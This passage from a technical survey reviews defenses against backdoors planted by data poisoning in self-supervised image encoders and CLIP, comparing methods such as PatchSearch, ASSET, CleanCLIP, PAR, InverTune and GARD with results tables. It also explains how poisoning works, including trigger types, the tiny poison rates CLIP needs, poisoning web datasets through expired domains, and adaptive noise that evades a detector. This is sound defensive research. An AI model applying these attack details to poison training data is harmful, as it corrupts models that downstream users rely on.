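A false-alarm rate of 12% is a problem for anyone who scans many encoders. If 1 in 100 published encoders had a backdoor, scanning 10,000 of them would flag about 75 backdoored encoders and 1,220 clean ones. SSL-Cleanse is also slower than DECREE and needs more data. Detection took about 20 minutes with 10% of the ImageNet-100 training images. In one test, accuracy fell from 80% to 71% with only 5% of the CIFAR-10 images.

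### Removing the backdoor

DECREE only detects backdoors, while SSL-Cleanse also tries to remove them. SSL-Cleanse keeps the suspect encoder f fixed and trains a copy, f′. For each image, it makes two altered versions, as in contrastive learning, and half the time it stamps the second with a trigger recovered for a different cluster. It then trains f′ to give the second version an embedding similar to f's embedding of the first. An image of a cat with the trigger should therefore get the same embedding as one without it. This process took about 7 minutes.

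On CIFAR-10, the ASR was between 38% and 82% before this treatment and below 2% after it. On ImageNet-100, it fell from between 32% and 45% to an average of 0.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average. Since this loss is so small, a defender might treat every flagged encoder, including false alarms. The treatment can't help with backdoored encoders that the detector misses, because it needs a recovered trigger.

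Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, proposed a way to remove backdoors without recovering a trigger. They copy the encoder and reorder the copy's neurons, which rearranges the weights but leaves the outputs unchanged. They then use clean images to train a curve of intermediate models that connects the original to the copy. Models near the middle of the curve still work on clean images, though less well, and their backdoor is much weaker because nothing in the training preserves it. A second curve, from one of these models back to the original, recovers some of the lost accuracy. For encoders, they run the whole procedure twice.

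Peng and colleagues tested it on BadEncoder, using 5% of the clean training data. For a CIFAR-10 encoder with STL-10 as the downstream task, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 4.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. With SVHN as the downstream task, the attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 10.3%, and clean accuracy rose by one point. The accuracy loss on STL-10 is much larger than the average loss with SSL-Cleanse, but Peng and colleagues started with a much stronger backdoor and didn't have to find its trigger.

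## PatchSearch and pair filtering: removing poisoned images and captions before training

A defender who trains an encoder can try to remove poisoned images before training the final version. Activation clustering does this using labels. Tejankar and colleagues designed PatchSearch for unlabeled images. It groups the images by their embeddings and looks for small patches that, when pasted on other images, move those images into the group the patch came from.

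PatchSearch was tested against the SSL-Backdoor attack on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training images. The attacker pastes a 50-by-50-pixel patch, covering about 5% of the image, onto half or all of the pictures in one category, such as Rottweilers. This poisons about 0.5% or 1% of the data.

### How PatchSearch works

The defender first trains an encoder on the suspect data without using any defense. This encoder should give the poisoned images similar embeddings, because they all contain the trigger. The defender then sorts the training images into 1,000 clusters with k-means.

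The next step is to find the part of an image that put it in its cluster. Grad-CAM, a common tool for explaining image classifiers, makes a heatmap of the regions that contribute most to the score of a chosen class. An encoder has no classes, so Tejankar and colleagues use the cluster centers as class weights and score an image for a cluster by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the cluster's center. The defender makes a heatmap for the image's own cluster and cuts out the 60-by-60 square with the highest values. This square should contain the trigger if the image is poisoned, and might contain something like a dog's face if it is clean.

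The defender then pastes the square on 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the cluster of the image it came from. This count is that image's poison score. A dog's face pasted on a picture of a bus will probably not move the picture to a dog cluster, but a trigger should move many images. The test images are the ones closest to their cluster centers, which are the hardest to move, and the test still works if a few of them are poisoned.

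To avoid scoring all 127,000 images, PatchSearch scores two random images from each cluster, gives the cluster the higher of the two scores, and drops the lowest-scoring quarter of the clusters. It repeats this with the remaining clusters until none are left. In total, it scores 2,000 + 1,500 + 1,125 + …, or about 8,000 images, which is 6% of the training set.

This search reliably finds a few poisoned images. In three of the test settings, between 96.5% and 99.5% of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned. The score is less good at finding every poisoned image, so in the last step the defender trains a small classifier. Its positive examples are training images with squares from the top 20 pasted on them at random positions, and its negative examples are training images without pasted squares. Some of the negative examples are actually poisoned, so the defender leaves out those with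 high poison scores and stops training early. The defender then deletes every image the classifier flags and trains a new encoder on the rest.

### Results on ImageNet-100

On average, the classifier found about 98% of the poisoned images, and about 55% of the images it flagged were poisoned. In one setting with 650 poisoned images, it removed about 1,570 images and missed around 8 of the poisoned ones.

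With 1% of the data poisoned, PatchSearch raised accuracy on triggered images from 38.2% to 63.7%, compared with 64.6% for an encoder trained on clean data. The ASR fell from 51.2% to 1.5%, and from 34.5% to 0.8% at the lower poisoning rate. Accuracy on clean images dropped by less than one percentage point at both rates.

A defender usually won't know whether the data contains poison. When Tejankar and colleagues ran PatchSearch on a clean dataset, it deleted about 6,000 images, or 5%. That was several times as many clean images as it deleted from the poisoned datasets, perhaps because the final classifier had only pieces of ordinary objects to learn from. Losing these images did little harm, as the new encoder's accuracy on images with the patch was 63.2%, compared with 64.6% without filtering.

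PatchSearch works only if the first encoder has learned the backdoor well. When that encoder was a small network, ResNet-18 trained with MoCo-v2, the ASR was 14.2%, and only about half of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned. Tejankar and colleagues therefore searched with a larger network that was easier to attack. They then trained the small network on the filtered data, and its ASR was 0.8%.

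The defender also must choose the square's size without knowing the trigger's size. If the size is wrong, most images get similar poison scores. Tejankar and colleagues therefore suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one whose scores vary most relative to their average. In a test with 100-by-100 triggers, PatchSearch reduced the ASR from 50.6% to 0.7%.

The method still assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object in the image. If the trigger were blended or spectral, a square cut from the image would contain only part of it.

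### i-CutMix and trusted data

Another defense, which takes less compute, changes the training so that small patches matter less. CutMix pastes a random crop from one training image onto another, and i-CutMix is a version for training without labels. The encoder learns to match the combined image to both originals, in proportion to the area each one covers. In the setting where PatchSearch reduced the ASR from 34.5% to 0.8%, i-CutMix alone reduced it to 4.9% and raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. Using both gave an ASR of 0.4% and a clean accuracy of 75.2%.

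The content of the pasted crop matters. In a test on one target category, Tejankar and colleagues replaced the crops with black boxes or random noise, and the backdoor remained about as strong as with no defense. They think crops from real images force the encoder to use the whole picture instead of relying on one small region. PatchSearch has the added advantage of identifying the poisoned images, which a defender can inspect and perhaps trace to their source.

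Another option is distillation, which trains a new encoder (the student) to imitate the backdoored one (the teacher) on trusted images. The student never sees the trigger, so it has little opportunity to learn how the teacher responds to it. The researchers who introduced SSL-Backdoor proposed this defense, and Tejankar and colleagues compared PatchSearch with the results those researchers had published. The table shows the comparison for ResNet-18 and MoCo-v2 with 1% of the data poisoned.

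| Defense | Trusted data, as a share of the training set | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50.1% | 34.0% |
| Distillation | 25% | 44.6% | 0.8% |
| Distillation | 10% | 38.3% | 0.9% |
| Distillation | 5% | 32.1% | 1.1% |
| PatchSearch | None | 49.4% | 1.0% |

Distillation removes the backdoor even with 5% trusted data, but the student then performs much worse than the teacher. Keeping the drop to about five points requires about 32,000 trusted images. However, distillation doesn't depend on the trigger being a patch, so it might still be useful where PatchSearch fails.

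### ASSET

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also uses trusted data, but only a small base set of clean, unlabeled images (1,000 in the main tests). It trains a separate network, the detector, to respond differently to poisoned and clean images. Training alternates between lowering a loss on the base set and raising the same loss on the suspect data.

Most of the suspect data is clean and resembles the base set, so the two steps' effects on clean images roughly cancel out. Poisoned images have no counterpart in the base set, so only the second step affects them, and they should end up with a high loss.

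For unlabeled data, the loss is the variance of the detector's k outputs,

L = (1/k) · Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²,

where fᵢ is the i-th output and f̄ is their average. Four outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a loss of 0, while outputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have a loss of 3. After training, clean images should therefore give flat outputs and poisoned images uneven ones.

This simple version works poorly when poison is rare, because a typical batch of suspect images contains almost none, so the second step mostly raises the loss of clean images. It also works poorly on backdoors that take a long time to learn, because the detector trains for so long that it can memorize which images are in the base set, and all the suspect images end up with a high loss.

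Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner loop that picks out the most suspicious images in each batch, and raise the loss only on those. The inner loop takes features from a model trained on the poisoned data and uses them to train a very small network to output 0 for the base set and 1 for the suspect batch. Clean images appear in both groups, so the network's outputs for them are uncertain. Images that it confidently labels 1 are more likely to be poisoned.

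To set the detector's cut-off, Pan and colleagues set aside the half of the data with the highest loss, fit a bell curve to the other half, and flag any image whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that curve. They don't need to know the poisoning rate, but they assume it is at most 50%.

They tested ASSET on CIFAR-10 in supervised learning, in self-supervised learning with SimCLR, and in transfer learning, where a defender adapts an existing model using labeled data that may be poisoned. The figures are averages over the attacks in each setting.

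| Setting | Attacks | Poisoned images found | Clean images wrongly flagged | Poisoned images found by the best other defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 7 | 95.8% | 1.5% | 83.5% |
| Self-supervised | 3 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 25.7% |
| Transfer | 4 | 97.2% | 0.5% | 70.4% |

ASSET's advantage is largest in self-supervised learning, but two of the three attacks there were patch attacks with success rates below 10%. The spectral attack of Li and colleagues is the more useful test. ASSET found 97.4% of that attack's poisoned images, compared with 36.8% for activation clustering adapted to run without labels. With ASSET, the attack success rate fell from 81.4% to 2.5%, though another table in the paper gives the starting figure as 61.4%.

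In transfer learning, the average ASR fell from 86.6% to 9.6%. Many older defenses did worse here than in supervised learning, because clean and poisoned images overlapped more in the adapted model's embeddings.

An attacker who knows every detail of ASSET, including the base set, can add noise to the poisoned images so that the detector gives them a low loss. In supervised learning, this reduced the share of patched images that ASSET found from 99.5% to 60.6%, and the ASR after filtering was 58.3%. Pan and colleagues still removed the backdoor by training the model to unlearn the images that ASSET had flagged, but clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 89.4%. The noise was much less effective when the attacker did not know which network architectures the defender used.

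The base set may be the main obstacle to using ASSET on web data. A thousand images can represent the ten classes of CIFAR-10 fairly well, but they may not represent millions of pictures from the Internet. Pan and colleagues also leave out CLIP because its training requires text.

### How little poison CLIP needs

Poison in image-caption data can be much rarer than in these tests. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues mentioned earlier, 75 patched pairs among 3 million (0.0025%) were enough to backdoor CLIP. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), citing *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, gives a higher figure for backdoors of 0.01% of the data, or 300 pairs in 3 million. It also reports that a targeted attack, which makes CLIP misclassify one particular image and needs no trigger,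 takes only 0.0001%, or 3 pairs.

Getting this many pairs into a dataset is realistic. Web-scale datasets often consist of captions and links to images, so anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the images behind its links. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that an attacker could poison 0.01% of such a dataset this way for $10. The paper contrasts this rate with the 1% to 10% that supervised attacks generally need, although the supervised face-recognition attack described earlier also used about 0.01%.

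### Filtering pairs by local density

Huang and colleagues use the rarity of the poison to detect it. The defender trains CLIP on the suspect data, draws random batches of 1,024 pairs, and compares the embeddings within each batch. Triggered images have similar embeddings, which form a tight group far from the clean images. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, however, the chance that the other 1,023 pairs in a poisoned image's batch are all clean is 0.9999¹⁰²³, or about 90%. In that case, even the image's nearest neighbors are far away. A clean picture of a beach, by contrast, will usually have other outdoor pictures close by.

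The simplest suspicion score for an image q is d(q), its distance to its k-th nearest neighbor, where k might be 16. A more refined score, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares this distance with the same distance for each of the k neighbors o:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) · Σₒ d(q)/d(o).

If q is at distance 0.9 from its 16th neighbor and each of its neighbors is at distance 0.6 from its own, the SLOF is 1.5. An image in a region of even density scores about 1. Huang and colleagues also use DAO (dimensionality-aware outlier detection), which raises each neighbor's ratio to a power that depends on how the data spreads out around that neighbor. With a power of 5, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 7.6.

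This is compatible with the work of Li and colleagues, who filtered poisoned images by removing the densest clusters. Both methods rely on the same tight group of triggered images. The group is dense in the full dataset, but at such low poisoning rates a small random batch rarely contains more than one of these images.

Huang and colleagues tested the scores on Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a public dataset of image-caption pairs. Many of its links no longer work, so they had 2.3 million pairs. The table gives the AUROC of SLOF with two image encoders, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. It also includes two other methods, both with ResNet-50: anti-backdoor learning and the detector from SafeCLIP, a training method designed to resist poison. In the clean-label attack, the trigger appears only on images whose captions already mention the target.

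| Attack | Anti-backdoor learning | SafeCLIP detector | SLOF, ResNet-50 | SLOF, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.279 | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Blended | 0.601 | 0.570 | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| Warping | 0.561 | 0.858 | 0.999 | 0.966 |
| Clean-label patch | 0.635 | 0.469 | 0.971 | 0.715 |

SLOF is close to perfect with ResNet-50 and clearly worse with ViT-B/16. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the data with a ResNet-50, whatever encoder the defender trains afterwards. The low figure for the clean-label attack on ViT-B/16 matters less because that backdoor had an ASR of only 19%.

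At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, only about 230 of 2.3 million pairs are poisoned, so even an AUROC of 0.999 does not produce a list containing only poisoned pairs. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores, about 230,000 pairs, nearly all of them clean. After retraining, the ASR was below 1% for most attacks and slightly higher for two, and clean accuracy hardly changed. For the patch trigger, removing 1% of the data was enough.

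The deleted pairs were probably not very useful anyway. Some of the highest-scoring images were placeholders with the message that an image was no longer available, still paired with the original picture's caption.

Huang and colleagues say that a defender can clean a dataset of this size in 15 minutes with four Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 4.1 hours for anti-backdoor learning on the same hardware. The 15 minutes covers only the scan. The defender first has to train CLIP on the suspect data, which took about 25 hours on four processors, and then train it again on the filtered data, so the full defense takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

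### An unintended backdoor in Conceptual Captions

When Huang and colleagues ran the filter on CC3M without adding any poison, they found a group of similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These pictures appear 798 times, which is about 0.03% of the data and more than many deliberate attacks need. They suspected that CLIP had learned them as an unintended backdoor.

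To test this, they used a version of the Neural Cleanse search to recover triggers from their own CLIP model, trained on CC3M, and a public OpenCLIP model, trained on the larger CC12M. When they added the recovered triggers to ImageNet pictures, the ASR was 92.4% on their own model and 98.9% on the public one.

The repeated pictures are certainly there, and a model would plausibly learn a strong link between them and their caption. The success rates are weaker evidence of a backdoor, because a search like this can also succeed on a clean model if the pattern is large enough. The evidence would be more convincing if the cake caption needed a much smaller pattern than ordinary captions do. The case for the public model is also less direct, because the count of 798 comes from CC3M, not from that model's training data.

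### RoCLIP and SafeCLIP

Yang and colleagues developed RoCLIP to train CLIP on suspect data without filtering it first. RoCLIP keeps a changing pool of random captions, about 2% the size of the dataset. In every third pass through the data, it trains the model to match each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of the image's own caption. The other passes use the original pairs. Throughout training, it also alters the images and captions at random, for example by cropping an image or replacing a word with a synonym.

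Suppose an attacker pairs a picture of a deer with a caption about a truck. The closest caption in the pool is likely to be about a deer or something unrelated, which weakens the false link between deer and truck. A clean picture of a deer also gets a new caption, but usually a suitable one.

This works only if the poisoned image isn't already close to truck captions. Yang and colleagues argue that it isn't, because CLIP learns poisoned pairs more slowly than clean ones early in training. Bansal and colleagues observed the opposite with blended triggers. Huang and colleagues' results for anti-backdoor learning suggest that which pairs CLIP learns first depends on the attack. Anti-backdoor learning treats pairs with a low loss as suspicious, so its AUROC of 0.279 means the patched pairs usually had a higher loss than clean ones. For the other triggers in the table, the AUROC was slightly above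 0.5.

Yang and colleagues trained on 1 million image-caption pairs from CC3M, including 150 with a patch trigger. RoCLIP reduced the attack success rate from 78% to 0%. They also attacked 16 individual images without using a trigger, and RoCLIP reduced the number misclassified as the attacker intended from 15 to 2.

RoCLIP reduced CLIP's ImageNet accuracy without further training from 9.6% to 6.6%, a loss of almost a third, although the RoCLIP paper describes its effect on this kind of classification as small. Accuracy also fell by more than four points on CIFAR-10 but rose on CIFAR-100. Classifiers trained on RoCLIP's image embeddings were mostly more accurate than those trained on CLIP's, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 rising from 70.5% to 79.0%.

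The caption pool may not be the main reason the defense stops backdoors. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs, the random alterations alone reduced the ASR from 42.3% to 0.3%, and the pool alone reduced it to 0.7%. The pool helped more against targeted attacks, which had a success rate of 75% with no defense, 12.5% with only the alterations, and 0% with the pool.

SafeCLIP, a later method from the same team, combines filtering with robust training. During training, it separates the pairs into a safe set and a risky set and treats the two differently. In tests by Huang and colleagues, its detector did reasonably well on patch and warping triggers but was close to guessing on blended and clean-label ones. These AUROC results cover only the detector, and the rest of the training may limit the damage from poisoned pairs that it misses. Huang and colleagues also note that SafeCLIP's developers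 say it is not robust when more than 0.5% of the data is poisoned.

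## CleanCLIP: fine-tuning a poisoned vision-language encoder

Most people who use CLIP download a trained model, so they can't filter its training data, and training a new model would cost too much. They can still fine-tune it by training it a little further on a much smaller dataset they trust. CleanCLIP, proposed by Bansal and colleagues, does this with a modified loss, and researchers usually compare newer defenses with it.

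### How a poisoned pair links a trigger to a caption

CLIP trains on batches of N image-caption pairs. Let uⱼ be the embedding of the j-th image and vⱼ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1, so that uⱼ·vⱼ is their cosine similarity. The loss is

L_CLIP = −(1/2N) · Σⱼ [ log( exp(uⱼ·vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uⱼ·vₖ/τ) ) + log( exp(uⱼ·vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ·vⱼ/τ) ) ],

where τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The first fraction compares an image's own caption with all the captions in the batch, and the second compares a caption's own image with all the images. Suppose a batch has two pairs and τ is 0.1. If an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other one, the first fraction is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88. Training pushes both fractions toward 1.

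Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a dog and changes the caption to "a photo of a banana". To reduce the loss on this pair, the image encoder has to move the picture's embedding toward the caption's. Another poisoned pair might be a bus with the same trigger and a similar caption. These pictures have little in common except the trigger, so the encoder can fit them most easily by responding to the trigger and ignoring everything else.

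Bansal and colleagues measured this effect by adding a blended trigger to 500 ImageNet pictures and calculating the squared distance between the embeddings of each picture and its triggered copy. The average was 0.4 in a clean CLIP model and 1.62 in a poisoned one. Since the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, these averages correspond to cosine similarities of 0.80 and 0.19.

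Further training on clean pairs with the same loss does little to break this link. Clean pairs don't contain the trigger, so the loss on them is the same whether or not the model responds to the trigger. The link can weaken only as a side effect of other changes to the model, which are usually small during fine-tuning.

### A second loss for images and captions separately

CleanCLIP adds a loss that trains the image encoder and the text encoder independently. It makes an altered copy of each image with AutoAugment, a standard set of strong distortions, and an altered copy of each caption by changing some of its words. Let ũⱼ and ṽⱼ be the embeddings of these copies. The added loss is

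L_SS = −(1/2N) · Σⱼ [ log( exp(uⱼ·ũⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uⱼ·ũₖ/τ) ) + log( exp(vⱼ·ṽⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(vⱼ·ṽₖ/τ) ) ],

and the full objective is

L_CleanCLIP = λ₁·L_CLIP + λ₂·L_SS.

The image half of L_SS uses no captions, so the encoder has to recognize an image by what is in it. Bansal and colleagues argue that this weakens the link between the trigger and the banana caption, while L_CLIP keeps ordinary images and captions matched.

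To test this, they trained CLIP from scratch on CC3M, with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 3 million and "banana" as the target. They then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on 100,000 clean pairs from the same dataset, with both loss weights set to 1. The table also shows the result of fine-tuning with L_CLIP alone.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy before | ASR before | ASR, L_CLIP alone | Clean accuracy, CleanCLIP | ASR, CleanCLIP |
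|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19.1% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 18.1% | 10.5% |
| Blended | 18.3% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| Warping | 18.8% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 18.7% | 0.1% |
| Clean-label patch | 19.3% | 83.6% | 70.1% | 19.0% | 11.1% |

CleanCLIP also reduced the average distance between a picture and its triggered copy from 1.62 to 0.57, close to the clean model's 0.4. Using L_SS alone brought the ASR below 1% for every trigger, but clean accuracy fell to between 11% and 13% because nothing kept images and captions matched. The combined loss was much less effective when used during the original training on poisoned data, where the ASR stayed between 88% and 99% for three of the four attacks.

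Backdoors triggered by a patch took the most clean data to remove. With 10,000 clean pairs, the ASR was still 53.0% for the patch but only 0.2% for warping, and with 50,000 pairs the patch's ASR was 50.3%. The source of the data also matters. When Bansal and colleagues took the 100,000 pairs from other caption datasets, they had to change the training settings, and clean accuracy fell to about 15%. The patch's ASR was 29.3% with one of these datasets and 2.5% with the other.

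An accuracy of 19% on ImageNet is too low for most uses. It is low because the training set was small. OpenAI's CLIP, which has the same kind of image encoder but was trained on 400 million pairs, reaches 59.6%. Bansal and colleagues therefore also backdoored OpenAI's model by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them with a patch. The backdoored model had an ASR of 94.6% and a clean accuracy of 58.4%. CleanCLIP, this time using 250,000 clean pairs, reduced clean accuracy to 57% and the ASR to 17%, which means the trigger still worked on about one image in six.

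### When backdoors survive fine-tuning

People who download CLIP often adapt it for their own task, and whether this removes a backdoor depends on how they do it. Some leave the encoder unchanged and train only a linear classifier on its embeddings. When Bansal and colleagues did this with a poisoned encoder and clean ImageNet data, the patch still had an ASR of 89.8%. When they fine-tuned the encoder with CleanCLIP first, the ASR was 3.7%.

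Fine-tuning the image encoder on 50,000 labeled ImageNet pictures reduced the attack success rate to at most 0.2% for all four triggers and raised accuracy to about 41%. Even 5,000 pictures removed the backdoors, but accuracy was then only 13%, so fine-tuning had probably erased much more than the trigger. The learning rate was ten times as high as in CleanCLIP, so the labels may not be the only reason this worked. The result is also a classifier for a fixed set of classes, which doesn't help someone who wants to keep using CLIP with any caption.

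Backdoors may also be easier to remove if the attacker added them after the model was first trained. In *CleanerCLIP*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) added backdoors to OpenAI's model by fine-tuning it briefly on poisoned data, then fine-tuned it on 500,000 clean pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss. The ASR of the warping trigger fell from 91.8% to 0.6%, whereas the same kind of trigger still had an ASR of 98.0% after clean fine-tuning in the models that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch. The ASR of the patch trigger fell only from 91.3% to 62.1%. But Xun and colleagues used five times as much clean data as Bansal and colleagues, so the timing of the attack may explain only part of the difference.

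### Triggers that CleanCLIP misses

The argument for CleanCLIP doesn't fully explain why it works, because the clean images contain no trigger and so the added loss never directly teaches the encoder to ignore one. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) suggests that CleanCLIP works because of the particular distortions in AutoAugment. Researchers had mostly tested triggers that were patches and overlays made of random noise, and AutoAugment's distortions are probably similar enough that an encoder trained to ignore the distortions also ignores the trigger.

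Singh and colleagues therefore tried more regular patterns on a version of OpenAI's model. CleanCLIP reduced the ASR to 14.2% for a patch of random noise, but only to 62.3% for a patch of thin colored stripes and 42.4% for the word "Watermarked" printed in red over the image. Giving the added loss more weight did not help against the striped patch, even when the weight was high enough to reduce clean accuracy. Adding stripes to the distortions let CleanCLIP remove a backdoor with blended stripes, but it still failed on the printed word. This is good evidence for their explanation, and it means a defender would have to guess roughly what the trigger looks like.

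CleanCLIP also does badly against BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP that optimizes its trigger. In tests by Xun and colleagues, the ASR was 99.3% with no defense, 96.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 69.9% after CleanCLIP. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, report an ASR after CleanCLIP of 77.5% for a transformer image encoder (ViT-B/32), but only 20.0% for a ResNet-50. Xun and colleagues also used a ResNet-50, with the same amount of clean data and the same learning rate, so something else must explain the 50-point gap between the two ResNet-50 results. The attacks had different target words, which may partly explain it. Because the results vary so much, a single figure for CleanCLIP against BadCLIP is not very informative.

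### Changing the captions or moving the embeddings

CleanerCLIP keeps both of CleanCLIP's losses and adds a third that uses rewritten captions. A program that extracts objects and their relationships shortens each caption, so "a small dog chases a red ball across the lawn" might become "small dog chases red ball". The defender also makes false versions by replacing the adjectives, the verb or the nouns, such as "small dog chases green ball". The added loss pulls the image toward the short true caption and pushes it away from the false ones.

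Xun and colleagues hope that random changes to the captions will disrupt the attacker's connection between the trigger and the target text. Against BadCLIP, CleanerCLIP reduced the ASR to 17.9%, compared with 69.9% for CleanCLIP, and its clean accuracy was 51.3%, compared with 52.6%. Against the blended trigger, the ASR was almost the same for both methods, at 12.8% for CleanerCLIP and 13.3% for CleanCLIP.

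CleanerCLIP uses 500,000 clean pairs but rewrites only a small random sample of the captions in each epoch. Xun and colleagues rewrote 1,000 for most attacks and 3,000 for BadCLIP, because they knew BadCLIP was harder to remove. A real defender wouldn't know which attack had been used, although rewriting 3,000 every time would add little work.

Their explanation for BadCLIP's strength is less certain. They say BadCLIP places triggered images among ordinary images of the target, leaving no separate cluster for CleanCLIP to break up. But in *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted the embeddings from a model with this backdoor and found that the triggered images did form a separate cluster.

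Perturb and Recover (PAR), the defense by Singh and colleagues, avoids strong distortions altogether. It makes the model's embeddings of clean images and captions move away from those of the poisoned model, on the assumption that a large enough change will destroy the backdoor. Let u⁰ⱼ be the poisoned model's embedding of the j-th image. The distance moved is

S_image = (1/N) · Σⱼ ‖uⱼ − u⁰ⱼ‖²,

and S_text is the same for captions. The objective is

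L_PAR = L_CLIP − ½·(S_image + S_text),

except that each distance counts only until it passes a chosen threshold. At first, training both moves the embeddings away and keeps images matched to their captions. Once both distances have passed the threshold, only L_CLIP remains, and the model recovers some of the accuracy it lost. The clean pairs can restore the match between a dog and its caption, but they contain nothing that would restore the link between the trigger and "banana".

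With 250,000 clean pairs, PAR reduced the ASR to 6.3% for the noise patch, 0% for blended noise and 18.1% for the printed word. CleanCLIP's figures were 14.2%, 19.5% and 42.4%. Both defenses lowered clean accuracy from about 57% to 53%. Singh and colleagues also removed the striped-patch backdoor using pictures generated by a text-to-image model, so the clean pairs don't have to be real.

### Finding the target or the affected labels first

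Unlike these methods, InverTune, by Sun and colleagues, starts by estimating the attacker's target. It then recovers a trigger and changes only the neurons that respond to it.

To find the target class, the defender searches for a single perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. The wrong answers should be spread over many classes in a clean model, but they tend to concentrate on the target in a backdoored one because the search exploits the backdoor. The defender compares how often the model predicts each class with and without the perturbation and chooses the class with the largest increase. This is much faster than searching separately for each class, but the defender still needs a list of classes that includes the target.

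The defender then searches for a trigger as Neural Cleanse does, but with the suspected target's caption in place of a label. Extra terms in the objective keep the stamped image similar to the original and limit how far its embedding moves. Next, the defender compares the model's activations on clean and stamped images, selects the layers that differ most, and uses k-means to group the neurons in those layers by how they respond. Fine-tuning changes only the most affected neurons, making their activations on stamped images match those on clean ones. A second term in the fine-tuning loss preserves the model's original similarities between clean images and captions.

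Sun and colleagues report that InverTune reduced BadCLIP's ASR from 98.4% to 0.5% with a tenth of the clean data that earlier methods needed. However, InverTune depends on first identifying the backdoor's target correctly. Wang, Cai and colleagues made a version of BadCLIP that targeted "banana" but had a trigger spread across the whole image. InverTune searched for the target with a small patch and wrongly identified it as "screen", and the ASR was still 72.6% afterwards. When they supplied the correct target, InverTune reduced the ASR to 3.5% with the same clean accuracy.

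*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a similar repair for CLIP models adapted to a particular classification task. The method reconstructs a trigger for every class, adds the most suspicious trigger to a small set of labeled clean images, and fine-tunes the model to classify those images correctly. This reduced the ASR to below 10%.

Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues proposed EftCLIP in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025). It uses a segmentation model to choose clean data for fine-tuning. The suspect CLIP model lists the objects it recognizes in an image, and the segmentation model tries to locate each one. If CLIP lists "umbrella" first for a picture of a boat and the segmentation model can't find an umbrella, the image probably contains a trigger. The defender records which other labels appear in such images, then fine-tunes CLIP as in CleanCLIP, using more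 clean examples of those labels.

The method identified 87% to 90% of triggered images, but Hossain and colleagues had added the trigger to these images themselves. A defender who has only clean images would have no triggered images for the method to identify.

EftCLIP's advantage over CleanCLIP is also small. On a model trained with 400 million pairs, EftCLIP had an ASR of 13.9% and a clean accuracy of 58.2%, compared with 17.0% and 57.0% for CleanCLIP. The two defenses may not have been run on the same poisoned model, because the CleanCLIP figures are the same as those Bansal and colleagues published, and their target was "banana" while Hossain and colleagues' was "umbrella". Hossain and colleagues describe their fine-tuning as efficient and their dataset as compact, but it was the same size as CleanCLIP's, with 250,000 pairs in this test and 100,000 in the tests on CC3M models.

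### GARD

GARD, the defense by Wang, Cai and colleagues, doesn't require knowing the target or recovering the trigger. Like CleanCLIP, it trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to an image and an altered copy of it. But GARD searches for the alterations to which the suspect model is most sensitive, while CleanCLIP takes them from a fixed set.

For each clean image, the defender makes two altered copies. One has a faint disturbance over the whole image, with each color value changed by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The other has a 32-by-32-pixel patch in the center. In both cases, the defender adjusts the alteration in six steps to move the image's embedding as far as possible from where it was. The model is then fine-tuned to minimize

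L_GARD = L_CLIP + 0.8·L_global + 0.8·L_patch,

where each of the last two terms is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity between an altered image's embedding and the original's. The defender holds the original's embedding fixed in these terms, so that the altered copy has to move back toward it. The search is then repeated on the updated model.

The patch can look different from the trigger and be in a different place. BadCLIP's trigger was a 16-by-16 patch in the bottom right corner, but a larger patch in the center raised the probability of the attacker's target more than that of any other ImageNet class. The type of alteration does matter. BadCLIP's ASR stayed at 99.8% without L_patch, and the ASR of BadVision, whose trigger covers the whole image, was 36.6% without L_global.

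Wang, Cai and colleagues compared five methods on OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder. The table gives the ASR for four of their six attacks.

| Defense | Clean data | Patch | Blended | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 500,000 pairs | 44.1% | 75.7% | 89.6% | 38.1% |
| CleanCLIP | 500,000 pairs | 31.5% | 0.1% | 77.5% | 18.4% |
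| PAR | 500,000 pairs | 41.2% | 0.1% | 19.6% | 11.8% |
| InverTune | 50,000 images | 6.1% | 2.0% | 4.7% | 55.7% |
| GARD | 20,000 images | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

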